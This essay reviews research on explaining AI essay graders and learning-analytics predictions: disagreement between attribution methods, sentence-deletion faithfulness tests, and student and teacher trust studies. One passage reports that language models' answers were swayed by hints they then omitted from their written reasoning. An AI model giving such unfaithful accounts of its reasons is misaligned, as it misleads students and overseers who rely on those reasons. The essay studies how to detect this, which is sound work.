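None of this shows which method was right. As a partial check, the researchers trained networks to predict results on weekly assignments in a course whose teacher had mapped which weeks built on which. Week 5 depended on week 4, and all three methods tested picked this up to some extent. Week 9 depended on weeks 5 and 6, but LIME missed this and the other two methods detected it only weakly. However, a network can predict results without using these dependencies, so a method that missed them could still describe the network accurately.

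### What a university could do with the disagreement

Suppose a university uses such a prediction to refuse a student a place on an advanced course, and the AI Act requires it to tell her the "main elements of the decision". The university might cite how she watched videos in the last few weeks if it used LIME, or her first week if it used CEM. If she was ill in week 1, only the CEM explanation would prompt her to object. A university that ran all five methods could send her the explanation that was hardest to dispute.

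Some of the disagreement is harmless because the methods answer different questions. The university could state which question each explanation answers, for example "compared with the average student" or "the smallest change that would have changed the result". The rest is error, since each method only approximates a complicated network, and finding that error requires a test of faithfulness.

A regulator could therefore require institutions to choose a method before making any decisions, state its reference and publish the results of such a test. This would stop an institution from choosing a different method for each complaint, though it would not establish one correct list of main elements.

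How a developer prepares the data can also matter. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME when a developer sorts numbers into bins, for instance by treating every evidence score from 0 to 3 as "low". Anyone can rerun the full experiment in about an hour on 12 processor cores, so a similar check should take a vendor little time or computing power.

One remedy is to use models that are interpretable by design, which avoids the choice of explanation method. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis that includes the 2022 experiment, concludes that education needs such models. Another is to ask teachers which explanation they believe. A follow-up study, *Trusting the Explainers* (2022), had teachers validate explanations for course design. Teachers can judge whether an explanation makes educational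 sense, but they cannot tell whether it matches how the network worked.

### Deleting the sentences that supposedly mattered

For language models, the most direct test is to remove the text that an explanation marks as important and see whether the score changes. Bueno and colleagues did this with 1,230 transcript segments from mathematics lessons, which models rated from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. For eight smaller language models trained for the task, SHAP ranked the sentences by their influence on the score. Nine LLMs each selected the ten sentences most influential for their own scores. The researchers deleted the sentences one at a time and had the same model score the transcript again.

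The table shows the average drop in score per deletion for six of the models, compared with deleting random sentences of similar length.

| Model | Who or what ranked the sentences | Ranked sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.039 | −0.004 |
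| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.017 | −0.008 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Deleting the ten sentences Qwen3 chose had the largest effect, lowering its score by about 0.4 points in total, so an LLM can sometimes identify text that influences it. Mistral Small's choices did hardly better than chance, and a school could not have guessed this difference from reading the two lists.

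SHAP and the LLMs mostly chose different sentences. Their lists of ten shared one or two sentences on average, and the rank correlation was close to zero (0.062). Bueno and colleagues concluded that SHAP was more faithful, partly because deleting the sentences the LLMs chose had little effect on the smaller models' scores. That seems a weak reason to me, since an LLM's explanation of its own score doesn't have to be true of another model. The reverse test provides stronger evidence, as deleting the sentence that SHAP ranked first for a smaller model often shifted an LLM's score immediately.

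Even the most accurate model, DeBERTaV3 large, gave scores that were off by 0.96 points on average. Giving every lesson the same middling score would have been just as accurate. An explanation can be faithful to a model that has learned very little about teaching, so testing faithfulness is only useful alongside testing accuracy. Deleting sentences also disrupts the conversation, which may change a score for reasons unrelated to the content of the deleted text.

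### Other tests of a language model's reasons

A tester can also plant a cue in the model's input and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which hints influenced models' answers but the models often left them out of their written reasoning. Newer reasoning models also rarely mentioned the hints. For the essay grader, a certifier could add a note that another teacher had given the essay 80. If the mark rose and the comment discussed only the quality of the evidence, the comment would be unfaithful. This test requires few resources and no access to the model's internals, but it can only detect the omission of cues that the tester thought to plant.

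Criterion scores are harder to test. Huang and colleagues found that scoring criteria did not work as separate controls inside small LLMs, and they offer two possible reasons. The models may merge criteria that the test keeps apart, or they may reproduce the halo effect, in which a human marker's overall impression of an essay often affects every separate score. If the second reason is right, a teacher's comment about weak evidence might fail the same kind of test. The researchers could not tell which reason was right because the essays they used had only overall human scores.

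Many evaluations use easier measures, such as text similarity or a language model's judgment. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) measured how similar the two groups' reasons were in wording. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025), GPT-4o compared 1,000 pairs of written reasons for accuracy and relevance. Each pair had one reason from a large model and one from a smaller model that had learned from it. GPT-4o judged the smaller model's reasons to be at least as good in about two-thirds of the pairs.

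These tests, like the benchmark for explanations of school subjects, can show that a comment is well written and correct, but not that it is faithful.

*Through the Sentence Lens* (2026) argues that existing explanations are either counterintuitive or too complex for classrooms. It tries to make the scoring itself more detailed by making predictions for individual sentences. A student who disagreed with her mark could then point to a particular sentence, although she still might not know why the model scored it that way.

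### Does an explanation make people trust a grade?

Most experiments with students have measured trust. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 people on an online course who graded one another's essays and their own. An algorithm adjusted each grade for how harsh and how reliable the graders were. Kizilcec randomly assigned participants to see one of three amounts of information and measured their trust on a scale from 0 to 6. The table shows average trust, separating people whose grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

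| What the participant saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only (39 people) | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and a description of the adjustment (34) | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The description, each peer's grade and the adjusted figures (30) | 2.77 | 3.89 |

In the first group, disappointed participants trusted the system less than the others did, by about one standard deviation, a large gap. There was no gap in the group given the description, but in the group given the full figures it was slightly larger than in the first, at 1.08 standard deviations. Among disappointed participants, trust was 0.7 points higher with the description than with the grade alone, or about 0.6 standard deviations, but the groups were small, so this estimate is quite uncertain.

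I don't think this result gives governments a good argument for telling students less, even though the full figures are closest to what the French list requires. A student who sees that one peer graded her far below the others has a good reason to trust the grade less. The experiment didn't establish which grades were wrong, so we can't tell justified distrust from confusion. But Kizilcec found that people rated their own understanding lower with the full figures than with the description alone, which suggests confusion played some part.

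Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation*, tested two explanations of an automated essay grader: a written account of how the system worked in general and a statement of its accuracy. Neither affected trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The difference between students' expected and actual grades had a large influence, as it did for Kizilcec's participants.

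Both explanations were about the grader in general, so the result gives reason to doubt that a leaflet would satisfy students, but it doesn't show that individual explanations fail.

A 2026 conference study, *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, found that telling people how SHAP works significantly increased their trust in an LLM's essay scores. The effect did not depend on their computational thinking skills. Increased trust is good if the scores are trustworthy, but a vendor could also use an impressive mathematical method to make students accept flawed ones.

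Hartmann and Hobert (2023), in *Explain AI-Based Essay Scorings without XAI*, focused on interface design instead of technical explanations, which they say users without knowledge of AI usually struggle to understand. Their experiment involved 245 students at a German university. A clear screen layout could well help more students than another attribution method, as long as the content is faithful.

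### Understanding, learning and catching mistakes

Explanations may give trainee teachers more than reassurance. In *Beyond Scores*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a platform that estimates from pupils' test answers which topics they have mastered. It shows the evidence for each estimate, why the system reached that estimate instead of another, and how different answers would change it. In a controlled study, 21 trainee teachers did assessment tasks before and after a single session.

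The platform appeared to help the trainees reflect on their assessments and make smaller errors in judging pupils. In interviews, they relied more on evidence and less on raw scores than before. Wei and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and with 21 participants the size of any improvement is very uncertain. It is also unclear from a single session whether the benefit would last into a teacher's first year. Errors of judgement are still a much better outcome to measure than trust, because a teacher can feel confident and be wrong.

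The researchers also interviewed seven experienced teachers before building the platform. All seven wanted to know the reasons for an AI system's results, and six said they would challenge a result that conflicted with their own judgement. This is easier to say in an interview than to do after a long day of marking. *Theoretical Foundations for Governing AI-Based Learning Outcome Assessment in High-Risk Educational Contexts* (Manganello, Nico and Boccuzzi, 2025) warns that visually compelling explanations may make teachers trust results they do not fully understand.

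Learning is harder to measure. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, argue that designers should judge explanations by what people learn from them, but acknowledge that an explanation's effect is difficult to isolate. A student's next essay may improve because the explanation helped, because a low mark made her work harder, or because her teacher spent a lesson on using sources.

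Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty note that explanations that support learning don't necessarily satisfy people, and that producing an explanation can teach more than receiving one. A teacher might therefore help the student more by asking her to work out why her essay scored 3 for evidence than by showing her a finished comment. For an appeal, however, she would need to be given the actual reason before the deadline.

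The ability to spot a wrong decision calls for a different experiment, in which the researcher knows which marks are wrong. Suppose 100 students get a correct mark and another 100 get one that is 15 points too low. Without an explanation, 40 in each group appeal. The school then tries two explanations:

| Explanation | Appeals against wrong marks | Appeals against correct marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
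| A friendly paragraph about the fairness of the system | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Criterion scores and weights | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The paragraph halves the number of complaints and might also raise students' reported trust. But students with wrong marks are now worse off than with no explanation. The scores and weights lead to slightly more appeals, 90 instead of 80, but most are now justified. An experiment that only measured students' trust in the grader could easily favour the paragraph.

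### Why the results don't add up to one answer

Researchers in most fields rarely test explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) counted 128 papers with such a test, or 0.7 per cent of those it examined. Most of the other papers made no claim about people. It is more worrying that only about half of the papers that did make such a claim had tested it. The count covers all uses of AI, so the share in education may be different.

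Many of the tests were also poor. Some asked participants only whether they thought something was explainable, yes or no. Others compared the researchers' explanation with one that had obvious flaws, such as grammatical errors. The review also criticises the use of college students because they are easy to recruit, although they would be the right people to ask about a university essay grader.

Reviews of educational AI show that there is little evidence to combine. *Systematic Literature Review* (2025) found 15 definitions of explainable AI in 19 education studies. *Integrating Explainable AI in Education* (Altukhi and Pradhan, 2026) found that few articles introduced a new approach for educational settings. *The Review of Studies on Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Educational Research* covers 35 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used methods such as SHAP and LIME. According to Swamy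 and colleagues, most educational research before the 2022 experiment had used only one explanation method, so it could not have revealed disagreement between methods.

The studies also measure different outcomes. *Explainability in Predictive Learning Dashboards*, a 2026 review of 22 studies, looks at educators' trust and their teaching decisions. Kizilcec measured trust by averaging answers about understanding, fairness, accuracy and trust in peers, whereas Wei and colleagues measured errors in teachers' judgements. Averaging results across the studies would mix students with teachers, and general explanations with individual ones. It would also hide the main result of Kizilcec's 2016 experiment, in which the information had no detectable overall effect on trust but, among disappointed participants, had opposite effects at different levels of detail.

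*XAI-Ed*, a workshop on explainable AI in education, describes a similar gap. According to its organisers, research has concentrated on the technical side, and the field still has to work out what explanations contribute to learning and how to evaluate this.

### Measuring what people do with an explanation

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, suggest evaluating explanations by whether people can act on them, a measure that could work across different systems. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. The teachers imagined using an AI system to place students in courses of different levels, and described what they would want to know and what they would do next.

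The researchers used these interviews to compile a catalogue of 12 categories of information and 60 actions. Some actions take place in the software, such as opening a student's file, and others outside it, such as talking to a colleague or a parent. A third group covers changes in what a person believes, including whether they trust the system. Developers can use the catalogue to state in advance which information should lead to which action, and then check whether it does.

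For example, a placement tool might recommend the basic course because a student's previous grade is missing. Its developer could predict that teachers who see this reason will look up the grade before accepting the recommendation. The explanation has worked if 45 of 50 teachers do so, but it has mostly failed if only 15 do, even if they found it clear. The same percentage could be calculated for a grading tool, whereas most trust questionnaires don't provide a measure that can be used for both tools.

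The measure would need two changes before a regulator could rely on it. It should count only appropriate actions, because one action in the catalogue is to trust the system more, which is a mistake when the system is wrong. It should also cover students. The teachers in the study placed students in courses, so students appear in the catalogue as people affected by a decision, not as users who can act for themselves. Interviews with students who had recently appealed a mark could help fill that gap.

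Manganello and colleagues propose a broader set of indicators for universities, based on an EU checklist for trustworthy AI and three theories of educational evaluation. The indicators would cover the long-term consequences of assessment as well as explanations. The researchers have not yet tested them, and present them as a starting point for consulting experts and running trials in institutions.

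### What a regulator could test today

Existing methods would already let a regulator test three of the things a student needs. The other three requirements in the table are harder.

| Requirement | Available test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | Change the essay, predict the new mark and run it again; plant a cue and check whether the reasons mention it | An agreed pass mark, and access to the grader |
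| The student understands it | Ask her to work out the mark for different scores | Agreed questions for each age group |
| She can contest a wrong mark | Plant errors, then count justified and unjustified appeals | Evidence that people appeal in the same way in real life |
| It gives the main elements | Compare several explanation methods | A rule for choosing between them |
| Each criterion has its own faithful reason | Examine the inside of an open model | A reliable method for closed commercial models |
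| It helps her learn | Compare later essays | A practical way to separate the explanation from everything else |

For the first requirement, a regulator could start with a modest threshold, such as requiring a vendor to show that its explanations correctly predict whether a mark will rise or fall in 90 per cent of test essays. The essay formula would meet this easily. A grader that uses a language model would have to mark each essay repeatedly, and if it failed, schools would at least know not to present its comments as reasons for the mark.

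The third requirement is the most useful to develop because it combines the first two. A student usually can't recognise a wrong mark unless the explanation is both understandable and true. Researchers could run the experiment on practice essays, so that no real grades were at risk, and tell participants afterwards which marks they had altered. They should also follow some appeals to the end. If a student spots the error but the school rejects her appeal because the teacher trusts the software, a better explanation for the student won't be enough.
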